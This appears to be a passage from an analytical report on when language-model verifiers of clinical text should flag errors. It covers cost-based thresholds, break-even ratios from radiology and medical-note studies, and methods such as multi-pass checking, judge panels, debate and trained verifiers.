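A missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it makes sense to accept several false alarms for each error caught. How many depends on the ratio of the two harms, which can also be used to calculate when a verifier should flag a statement. But some of the assumptions behind that calculation don't hold in clinics.

### When a single flag is worth raising

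Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong. C_false is the cost of flagging a correct claim, and C_miss is the extra cost of letting a wrong claim pass when a flag would have led someone to fix it. A flag is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. Not flagging costs p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

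p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and count each false alarm as one unit of harm. Flagging a claim is then better than passing it if the claim's chance of being wrong is above 1 / (1 + 20), or about 4.8%. If 100 claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong, flagging them all produces about 90 false alarms, or 90 units of harm. Passing them all misses about 10 errors, or 200 units. Flagging is better even though about nine in ten flags are false, so low precision doesn't prove that a verifier flags too much. If each claim had only a 2% chance of being wrong, flagging them all would do about 98 units of harm and passing them all about 40, so passing would be better.

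| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

### When a whole system's flags pay

A hospital usually sees a verifier's flags, not the probabilities behind them. It can still compare what the true flags save with what the false alarms cost. The flags pay if true flags × C_miss is greater than false alarms × C_false, which means

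C_miss / C_false > false alarms / true flags

On the 1,000 radiology reports that o3 checked, the single prompt produced 179 false alarms and 12 true flags, while a three-pass version produced 74 false alarms and 14 true flags. The single prompt does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the three-pass version, the threshold is about 5 times.

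| Type of report | Single prompt: false, true | Break-even | Three passes: false, true | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 17, 2 | 8.5 | 8, 2 | 4.0 |
| Ultrasound | 27, 3 | 9.0 | 14, 4 | 3.5 |
| MRI | 50, 3 | 16.7 | 22, 3 | 7.3 |
| CT | 85, 4 | 21.3 | 30, 5 | 6.0 |
| All | 179, 12 | 14.9 | 74, 14 | 5.3 |

An overall figure can hide a type of report on which flags aren't worth raising. If a miss is 18 times as harmful as a false alarm, the single prompt does more good than harm overall but not on CT reports, so a hospital would do better to use it only on the other three types. These ratios are based on very few true flags, though, and the confidence intervals for precision put the overall break-even ratio anywhere from 8 to 29 for the single prompt and from 3 to 10 for the three-pass version. It is more certain that the three-pass version is better, whatever the ratio, because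 it found the same 12 errors plus two more, with 105 fewer false alarms.

Kim and colleagues value a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute and assume that reviewing a flagged report takes between 30 seconds and two minutes. If time is the only cost, a false alarm costs $2.37 to $9.48. Catching an error must then be worth at least $35 to $141 for the single prompt to break even, or $13 to $50 for the three-pass version. An earlier version of the study, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), assumed a flat $3 per review. At that rate, reviews and computing together cost $586 per 1,000 reports with the single prompt and $270 with three passes, or about $49 and $19 for each real error found.

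The break-even formula assumes that readers fix every error the verifier flags. If they fix only half, the required ratio doubles, from 15 to 30 for the single prompt.

The break-even ratio can also be below 1. Qwen3's precision of 90% on the Kunming reports gives a ratio of 0.11, so its flags would be worth having even if a false alarm were nearly nine times as bad as a miss. For contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 75%, which gives a ratio of 0.33. At either level of precision, a hospital hardly needs to know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

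### Verifiers that raise many false alarms and still miss errors

When missing an error would be very harmful, the rule calls for a low threshold, which produces many false alarms. This helps only if the extra flags catch real errors. In several tests, verifiers flagged a lot of correct text and still missed many errors.

The clearest case is omissions in notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors in three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite. In August 2026, they tested whether a verifier detects omissions. They removed one fact from complete notes to make 293 versions, and added or changed one fact to make another 202. GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning, checked each note against the transcript under eight combinations of instructions and answer formats.

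When a fact had been added or changed, the model scored the faulty note below the complete version in 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Two of the eight versions asked for a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness. With these, the model flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Without the question about completeness, it flagged about 10% of the notes with an omission and 7% to 9% of the complete notes. Asking the model to look for omissions mostly made it flag notes more often, whether or not anything was missing.

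Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text to point to. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that did this in separate steps, and flagged a note only if it lacked a critical fact, caught 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that did both steps with extended reasoning caught 36.9% of the omissions and flagged 6.2% of complete notes. In the 57 cases where the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the stepwise system caught none and the single prompt caught four.

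The results may not apply to every model. A Gemini model given one of the original prompts caught about 20% of omissions with false-alarm rates below 4%. Fox and colleagues also sell evaluation software. Their own method produced the lists of facts used to define omissions, and a good short note could leave out some of those facts.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms and missed errors in medical reasoning. It used 6,500 exam-style questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a faulty one, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. Verifiers judged every step. The table covers the faulty chains, which contain both wrong and correct steps.

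| Verifier | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 14% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 28% |
| TxGemma-9B | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar data | 24% | 5% |

TxGemma-9B, a small medical model from Google, flagged about as many correct steps as Claude Opus 4.5 did but missed three times as many wrong ones. QwQ-32B flagged correct steps almost as often as wrong ones. Some correct steps follow a mistake and may look suspicious for that reason, so these false-alarm rates could be higher than they would be on reasoning without mistakes.

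The trained Qwen3-8B was much better overall, but its results varied widely by type of error. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers. Its weakest results were 53.4% for missing prerequisites (steps that later reasoning depends on), 67.2% for false medical facts, and 68.8% for safety errors such as a missing allergy check. Like omissions in notes, missing prerequisites and safety checks are hard to spot because there may be nothing on the page that looks wrong.

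Including examples of safety errors in the training data raised recall on those errors by 20 percentage points, but it also raised the share of error-free chains with at least one false alarm by 1.6 points. If one chain in 100 contained a safety error, the verifier would catch about two more errors and wrongly flag about 16 more chains in every 1,000. That is worthwhile if missing a safety error does more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly flagging a chain.

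For *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,024 versions of real radiology reports. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of them and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 54.0%. The table pools their results for CT, MRI and X-ray.

| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion in the right frontal lobe moves to the left | 68% | 52% |
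| Impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradiction | A stable cancer becomes a progressive one | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent scan after a normal result | 78% | 66% |

Even these rates may overstate the models' accuracy. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues also asked for the type of error, and GPT-4.1 both flagged the report and named the right type in only 48% of cases. In some of the other cases, it may have flagged a report because it objected to a correct statement, not because it found the error. The test can't show how often this happened, and it gives no false-alarm rate because every report contained an error. Both models were more than a year old when the study appeared in June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

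### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The rule gives all missed errors the same weight, but the harm from a miss depends on the error and on whether someone else will catch it. A radiologist would probably notice "metal calcifications" at once, so a verifier that misses them does little harm. A lesion reported on the wrong side of the brain is easier to overlook and could lead to surgery in the wrong place. If missing a wrong side is as harmful as 200 false alarms, and missing a misnumbered conclusion is only as harmful as one, the thresholds for flagging them are 0.5% and 50%. A verifier that gives each report a single score can't apply both thresholds.

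Fox and colleagues graded facts by severity. When their stepwise system also flagged notes that lacked a less important "supporting" fact, it caught 59.0% of omissions, up from 24.6%, but it flagged 35.7% of complete notes, up from 2.7%. The additional flags fell on 34% of the notes with omissions and 33% of the complete ones, about what random flagging would achieve. The severity grades were therefore useful, but uncertain. A physician on the study team graded ten of the facts behind the system's flags without seeing its grades, and agreed that one was critical. After reviewing the context, the physician agreed on six and considered all ten clinically important.

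The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the claims to which the verifier assigns a 5% chance of error should be wrong. Language models' scores can be too coarse for that. One of Fox and colleagues' verifiers could give any score from 0 to 10 but used only four different values for 198 notes, too few to place a 4.8% threshold accurately.

Probabilities that are accurate in a test can be badly wrong in a hospital where errors are rarer. Suppose half the notes in a test contain errors, and the evidence gives one note a 4.8% chance of containing one, or odds of 1 to 20. In a hospital where only 1% of notes contain errors, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,980, or a 0.05% chance. Flagging that note would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

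Fox and colleagues found that a threshold that worked on their test notes failed on real ones. Their single prompt flagged every note that scored below 10, which gave a false-alarm rate of 6.2% on the test notes. Of 174 real notes in which reviewers had found no errors, it flagged 44.2%. The reviewers may have missed omissions in some of those notes, but the threshold clearly needed to change. With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes that reviewers had cleared.

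The most important assumption is that readers judge each flag on its merits, however many false alarms they have seen. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 10 errors. With a strict threshold, a verifier flags six of the errors and raises 20 false alarms. Readers act on 80% of the true flags, fixing about five errors. With a looser threshold, it flags nine errors and raises 180 false alarms, but readers act on only 40% of the true flags and fix about four errors. Raising recall from 60% to 90% reduces the number of errors fixed whenever it makes readers more than a third less likely to act on a true flag.

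This also raises the threshold for a single flag. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that a reader acts on each of the next ten true flags by one percentage point. Each false alarm then loses a tenth of a correction on average, which adds a harm of C_miss / 10 to the reader's lost time. If a miss is 20 times as bad as the time lost to a false alarm, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 13%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The threshold never falls below 9%, however bad a miss is, because the harm from lost corrections grows in proportion to the harm from a miss.

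The numbers in these two examples are invented. Doctors override most drug alerts, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly readers stop acting on a language model's true flags as false alarms accumulate. Without that measurement, a hospital can't calculate the best threshold, even if it knows how much harm every error does.

### For and against tolerating false alarms

A missed dose error can kill a patient, while a false alarm may take only a minute to dismiss. The single-prompt radiology system raised about 16 flags for each real error it found. If only one missed error in 10,000 were fatal and each flag took a minute to check, preventing one death would take about 2,700 hours of radiologists' time, or roughly $750,000 at the wage that Kim and colleagues use. The three-pass version would need about 1,050 hours, or $300,000. Many people would consider either a reasonable price for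 a life, and the same work would also correct 9,999 other errors. Some of those corrections would matter, since half of the 18 real errors that Kim and colleagues found across three sets of reports were wrong locations. A clinician can also overrule a false alarm immediately, whereas a missed error stays uncorrected until someone notices it.

The opposing argument is that the lost minute may be the smallest part of the harm from a false alarm. A doctor who believes a false alarm about a correct dose may change it to a wrong one, so the verifier causes the kind of error it should prevent. If this happens after one false alarm in ten, and the new error is as harmful as a missed one, then a false alarm does at least a tenth as much harm as a miss. A miss can then be at most 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, however deadly the errors are. The single prompt breaks even only when a miss is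 15 times as harmful, so it could never be worth using under these assumptions, though the three-pass version still could. One in ten isn't an extreme assumption. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students left out the safe drug after most false alarms, though that often does less harm than giving a wrong dose.

So the severity of missed errors can't by itself determine how many false alarms to accept, because when errors are more severe, misleading or exhausting the reader also does more harm. Tolerating false alarms makes the most sense when a reader can quickly check a flag against a reliable source, such as a flagged dose against the patient's record. It makes much less sense when the flag contradicts a clinician's judgment and there is no source to check, or when software acts on the flag without human review.

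False alarms are also quicker to dismiss when the flag specifies the suspected error. Fox and colleagues' stepwise system lists the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a reader can check for it in seconds. Their single prompt catches more omissions and costs about a tenth as much to run (4.6 cents per note instead of 45), but it gives only a score, so the reader has to compare the whole note with the transcript to dismiss a false alarm.

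## What reduces false alarms without losing real errors?

Some remedies for false alarms only make the verifier flag less, so that it also misses more real errors. Others improve its discrimination (d′).

Cautious prompts mostly change a model's threshold for flagging errors, as they did for Llama 3.1-70B in Zhang and Beheshti's paired test. Adding labelled examples to a prompt can have a similar effect. In *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o checked 597 MEDEC notes with the help of passages from the Mayo Clinic's website. Adding a few labelled examples cut the false-alarm rate from 41% to 11%, but recall fell from 58% to 28%. Changing the threshold alone to reach the same false-alarm rate would have left recall at about 21%, so the examples only slightly improved the model's ability to tell errors from correct statements.

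A prompt that sets out a procedure may do more. *RadCoT*, published in September 2026, tested a six-step prompt modelled on how radiologists review a report section by section. The prompt raised the average F1 of seven models from 0.77 to 0.85. But 900 of the 1,200 reports contained errors, and when errors are that common, F1 can rise just because a model flags more.

### Three passes over each radiology report

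The three-pass system built by Kim, Lee and colleagues has the best evidence from real reports. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, extracts the findings and the conclusion. It leaves out headers, clinical history and notes on technique.
2. o3 lists candidate errors in the extracted text.
3. In a separate prompt, o3 re-examines each candidate in the context of the full report and drops those that are acceptable in routine practice.

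The researchers tested three setups on the same 1,000 reports: this system, a single o3 prompt, and a version with extraction but no separate re-examination. Two physicians checked every flag, and two radiologists made the final decision.

| Version | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Extraction, then single prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
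| Three passes | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

Nobody searched the unflagged reports for missed errors, so total recall is unknown. The versions can still be compared, because each one found every error that the simpler version had found. Raising the threshold would not normally remove 105 false alarms and keep every real error, so the three passes probably improved the system's ability to tell real errors from false alarms. But the evidence that they lose no real errors is weak, because a system that lost 10% of them would still keep all 13 about a quarter of the time.

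Two radiologists also sorted 30 false alarms from each version by cause. The numbers in brackets are estimates for all of each version's false alarms, scaled up from its sample.

| Why the flag was false | Single prompt | With extraction | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording was clinically equivalent to the suggested term | 12 (72) | 14 (70) | 16 (39) |
| The statements didn't really conflict | 11 (66) | 13 (65) | 13 (32) |
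| A header or history differed from the main text | 3 (18) | 0 | 0 |
| The statements concerned different parts of the body or report | 2 (12) | 1 (5) | 0 |
| Only an abbreviation, spelling or format differed | 2 (12) | 1 (5) | 0 |
| The extraction step had introduced the discrepancy | 0 | 1 (5) | 1 (2) |

Extraction mostly removed the superficial false alarms. It did little about the first two causes, which call for clinical judgment. After three passes, those two causes account for a larger share of the remaining false alarms, but the estimated number from those causes fell by nearly half.

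Two reports show the kind of false alarm that the third pass is meant to catch. One described no masses in the lower pelvis but cancer that had spread to the pelvic bones. The other described a liver with normal morphology and numerous lesions. Both simpler versions flagged these as contradictions, but the pelvic cavity and the pelvic bones are different places, and a liver can have a normal overall shape with lesions inside it. The three-pass system flagged neither report.

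The study leaves some doubt about how much the third pass contributed. Its cost analysis lists 88 candidates entering the third pass, which is also the number of reports still flagged at the end. If both figures were right, the third pass would have removed no flags, so one of them is probably a mistake.

The gains also depend on the reports and the model. On 300 already clean chest X-ray reports from the Open-i collection, extraction raised false alarms from 22 to 41, and the full system reduced them to 17. When o4-mini, a smaller model, replaced o3 on the main 1,000 reports, the system found 12 real errors and precision fell to 8.1%, which implies about 136 false alarms. Most of the improvement over a single o3 prompt was therefore lost.

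The true precision may be somewhat higher than 15.9%, because Kim, Lee and colleagues counted typing errors as false alarms, along with any candidate they couldn't confirm from the images.

The cost model adds the price of running the models to the reviewers' time:

cost = model cost + flagged reports × minutes per report × $4.74

| Review time per flagged report | Single prompt | Three passes | Saving per 1,000 reports |
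|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $465 | $214 | $251 |
| 1 minute | $920 | $423 | $497 |
| 2 minutes | $1,828 | $839 | $989 |

Reviewers account for at least 97% of the cost in every case, so the extra passes add little to the total. The cost model uses the same review time for every flag. But the remaining false alarms are harder to judge than a mismatched header, and the saving would disappear if each remaining flag took about 2.2 times as long to review.

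### Combining several verdicts

Another approach is to combine the verdicts of several verifiers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain an error, and two verifiers each have 80% recall and 80% specificity. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the faulty notes and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the correct ones. Compared with using one verifier, requiring both to flag a note cuts false alarms from 180 to 36, but it also cuts the real errors caught from 80 to 64. Flagging a note when either verifier flags it catches more real errors but raises more false alarms.

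However, language models tend to make the same mistakes. If each of two verifiers wrongly flags a share q of correct notes, and the correlation between their mistakes is φ, both will flag a share q² + φq(1 − q) of those notes. The last column uses φ = 0.39.

| Rule | Independent: errors caught, false alarms | Correlated: errors caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 80, 180 | 80, 180 |
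| Both must flag | 64, 36 | 70, 92 |
| Either may flag | 96, 324 | 90, 268 |

A hospital could also cut false alarms by raising the threshold of a single verifier. At 36 false alarms, that verifier would catch about 47 errors, 17 fewer than two verifiers whose mistakes are independent. If the pair's mistakes are correlated, it produces 92 false alarms and catches 70 errors. A single verifier with as many false alarms would catch about 66, so the second adds only about 4.

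The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

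Some of the shared mistakes look like over-criticism. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and about half of those mistakes were verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. Requiring judges to agree can't remove a false alarm that every judge raises. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because the people often disagreed too, and at least 80% of them chose the same answer on only 179 items. Even on those 179 items, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

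Other subjects show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Kohli found that sharing a developer made only a small difference, with a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers.

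A verifier from another developer can still be useful, mainly because it misses fewer errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and verifiers of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Verification improved the accepted answers most when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver. Strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Larger models tended to reject fewer correct answers.

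Real systems that combine verdicts show the expected trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. In the cardiology study, keeping only the flags that the second judge also raised would have removed 122 of 235 verifier errors but lost 50 of 284 true hallucinations. Huang and colleagues' procedure checks a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. On 1,000 graded proofs, it raised GPT-5 mini's recall from about 66% to 82%, but it also raised the rejection rate for proofs labelled correct from 8% to 15%. Measured against those labels, d′ rose only from 1.8 to 1.9, although many of the rejected proofs that had been labelled correct turned out to contain errors. Taking a majority vote over several checks made almost no difference to the results.

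Flagging on any objection works worst when the objections have causes other than real errors, such as the failed searches in the citation study by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger. In that study, a conservative program without a language model caught only 82% of the bad references, but it flagged 5% of the genuine ones. The language models that searched flagged 43% to 48% of the genuine references.

### Debate between models, with and without evidence

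In a debate, the verifiers see each other's arguments before a final verdict. BLUEmed gives two copies of a model the same note but different evidence. One copy gets passages from the Mayo Clinic, and the other gets passages from WebMD, a consumer health site. If they disagree about the verdict or about which term is wrong, each answers the other's argument. A third copy, the judge, reads the arguments and passages from both sites, but not the note itself. A set of rules can then cancel a flag, for example if neither debater has named both a wrong term and its replacement.

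The published results for GPT-4o, without worked examples, give these rates on the MEDEC notes:

| Setup | Recall | Correct notes flagged | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 58% | 41% | 61% | 0.4 |
| Debate without evidence | 87% | 79% | 54% | 0.3 |
| Full system | 62% | 26% | 72% | 0.9 |

Debate without evidence mostly made GPT-4o flag more notes. The full system cut false alarms from 226 to 75, but it also caught far fewer real errors, 193 instead of 270. Raising the threshold for flagging would have lost even more. With the d′ of the evidence-free debate, a verifier that flagged 26% of correct notes, as the full system did, would catch only about 37% of errors.

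The study doesn't test the evidence and the rules separately, so it isn't clear which helped more. The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.2, a newer model, was right on 60% of notes in the same system, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Worked examples improved GPT-4o's accuracy slightly but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false-alarm rate from 24% to 78%. Even with GPT-4o, only about 2% of flagged notes would contain errors if 1% of all notes did.

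### Abstaining, and reading the right passage

A verifier can also abstain. *CLAIMGATE* gives Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, five retrieved rules and has it restate the claim, choose one rule, and quote the deciding words. The model then labels the claim and the quotation only as the same, different or unrelated. Ordinary software converts that label to "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". If no rule applies, the result is always "not covered".

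On 141 claims about traffic law, this method had the same accuracy as asking for the verdict directly, about 80%, but made different mistakes. The published totals imply the following:

| | Direct verdict | Verdict set by software |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught, of 59 | 45 | 39 |
| True claims called false, of 66 | 10 | 1 |
| False claims called true, of 59 | 3 | 4 |

The method removed nine of the ten false alarms but lost six of the 45 real errors the model had caught. Most of the removed false alarms concerned true claims containing "can't", "don't need" or "only". Comparing two plain sentences seems to be easier for the model than working out a double negative. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.7 to 2.6, although the second value is imprecise because only one false alarm remained.

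The researchers tried a second prompt to confirm each "contradicted" verdict, but the model discarded most of the correct verdicts. The same approach seems to have worked in the radiology system, which used a much stronger model. The larger Qwen2.5-14B caught more false claims than the smaller model, but it made 13 serious errors instead of 5, mostly because it was too strict. For example, it rejected the correct legal alcohol limit for drivers in Florida because the law's wording was slightly different.

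Limiting the search to federal law and the law of the relevant state helped the verifier find the evidence. One of the top five results contained the deciding rule for 92.5% of test claims, compared with 79.1% without the restriction. But showing the model only a 75-word excerpt instead of the surrounding section raised the number of serious errors from 5 to 15, because legal definitions often appear elsewhere in the section.

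On 148 claims about allergies, the system did equally well with excerpts and longer sections of the official guidance, probably because each paragraph of medical guidance makes sense alone. It made 5 serious errors with the guidance and 20 without it. Most of the 20 were true claims that the model called false because the guidance was recent, such as the 2023 change to US advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergy. Access to current guidance therefore directly reduces false alarms caused by outdated knowledge. However, the researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no clinician had reviewed the labels.

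### Re-checking with a limit

A system can let a model revise its work after an objection and then check the revision. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the related task of identifying six symptoms and a family history of bowel cancer in clinical notes. A false alarm here is a finding that the system reports but the note doesn't support.

Llama 3.1 8B answers yes or no for each finding and quotes its evidence. A verifier then checks that the quotation is in the note and supports that finding. If the check fails, Llama reconsiders its answer. The cycle stops after at most five rounds, and unresolved cases go to a person.

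Across 4,033 answers, precision rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, while recall hardly changed, from 70.5% to 70.2%. False findings fell from about 153 to 88, and the system lost about two true ones. The most common error was attaching a real quotation to the wrong finding, such as citing a sentence about rectal bleeding as evidence of abdominal pain. Checking only that the quotation existed would have missed this error.

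The benefit was concentrated where the first answers were poor:

| Finding | Precision before | Labels corrected | Labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal pain | 47% | 43 | 8 |
| Abdominal pain | 79% | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal bleeding | 80% | 20 | 1 |
| Weight loss | 89% | 1 | 3 |
| Constipation | 91% | 4 | 5 |
| Diarrhea | 94% | 2 | 7 |

For the last three findings, re-checking corrected 7 labels but made 15 correct ones wrong. Chanhnourack found the same problem with answers that were mostly right. A hospital could turn re-checking on only for the findings where it helps. The labels came from one clinician, so some of the changes may be scored wrongly.

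### Training a model to verify

In the paired study, medical training seemed to improve the 27B Gemma model's discrimination. A more direct approach is to train a model to verify. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method of doing this without physician labels. GPT-4o writes medical texts with and without errors of a chosen severity, then grades them. Only examples whose grade closely matches the intended severity go into the training set.

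Physicians graded 840 test texts on a four-level risk scale. The table treats the two higher levels as unsafe and shows each rate before and after training.

| Model | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% → 92% | 4% → 44% | 0.4 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 79% | 35% → 21% | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 84% | 36% → 25% | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% → 85% | 19% → 17% | 1.7 → 2.0 |
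| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 14% → 9% | 2.1 → 2.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from training in practice, because it caught more unsafe texts and flagged fewer safe ones. Llama 3.2 3B became much better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones, but it went from flagging almost nothing to flagging nearly half of the safe texts. Training mainly made GPT-4o flag fewer texts, as might be expected, since GPT-4o had also written and graded the training examples.

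Combining the two trained GPT models didn't improve discrimination either. Together they caught 87% of unsafe texts but flagged 18.5% of safe ones, more than either did alone, for a d′ of about 2.0. "Safe" texts could contain minor errors, so some flags on them weren't entirely false. The test was also quite different from routine use, because more than half of the texts were unsafe and many of their errors were deliberate.

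### What the clinician sees

Some false alarms will remain, and how a system presents them affects how much time they take. MedVAL's four risk levels call for no review, optional review, required review or a rewrite. AI Consult's traffic-light display interrupts the user only for red alerts. But grading severity is harder than detecting a problem. After training, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.85 for separating safe from unsafe texts and 0.59 for choosing among the four levels. A false alarm graded too high would still interrupt the user.

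Wang and colleagues suggest that confident flags on factual errors, such as a wrong side or unit, should trigger an automatic alert, while possible omissions and contradictions should only prompt a radiologist to check. This fits their results, since Qwen3's precision was lower on those two types. Kim, Lee and colleagues would also vary the timing, sending alerts almost immediately for emergency scans and in batches before the next visit for outpatients.

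Both radiology systems give a reason for each flag. In the system by Kim, Lee and colleagues, the reviewer sees the reason beside the report and accepts or rejects the flag with one click. In the Kunming study, three radiologists rated Qwen3's reasons 4.57 out of 5 on average. But all the reports in that rating contained confirmed errors, so the score is weak evidence of whether a reason helps a reader recognise a false alarm.

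Human reviewers could also start with the claims on which verifiers disagree. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the 681 disputed items and 9% of the 319 unanimous ones. Reviewing every disputed item would have covered about 250 of the 280 wrong verdicts, but reviewers would have had to check more than two-thirds of all items.

Hooman and colleagues sent far fewer answers to human review, 61 of 4,033. But about 297 of the final answers were wrong, so the review could have covered at most about a fifth of them. They also tried using the model's uncertainty to find missed symptoms. Of 571 uncertain "no" answers, 53 were wrong. A second automated review recovered 5 of the 53 missed symptoms and added 35 false ones.
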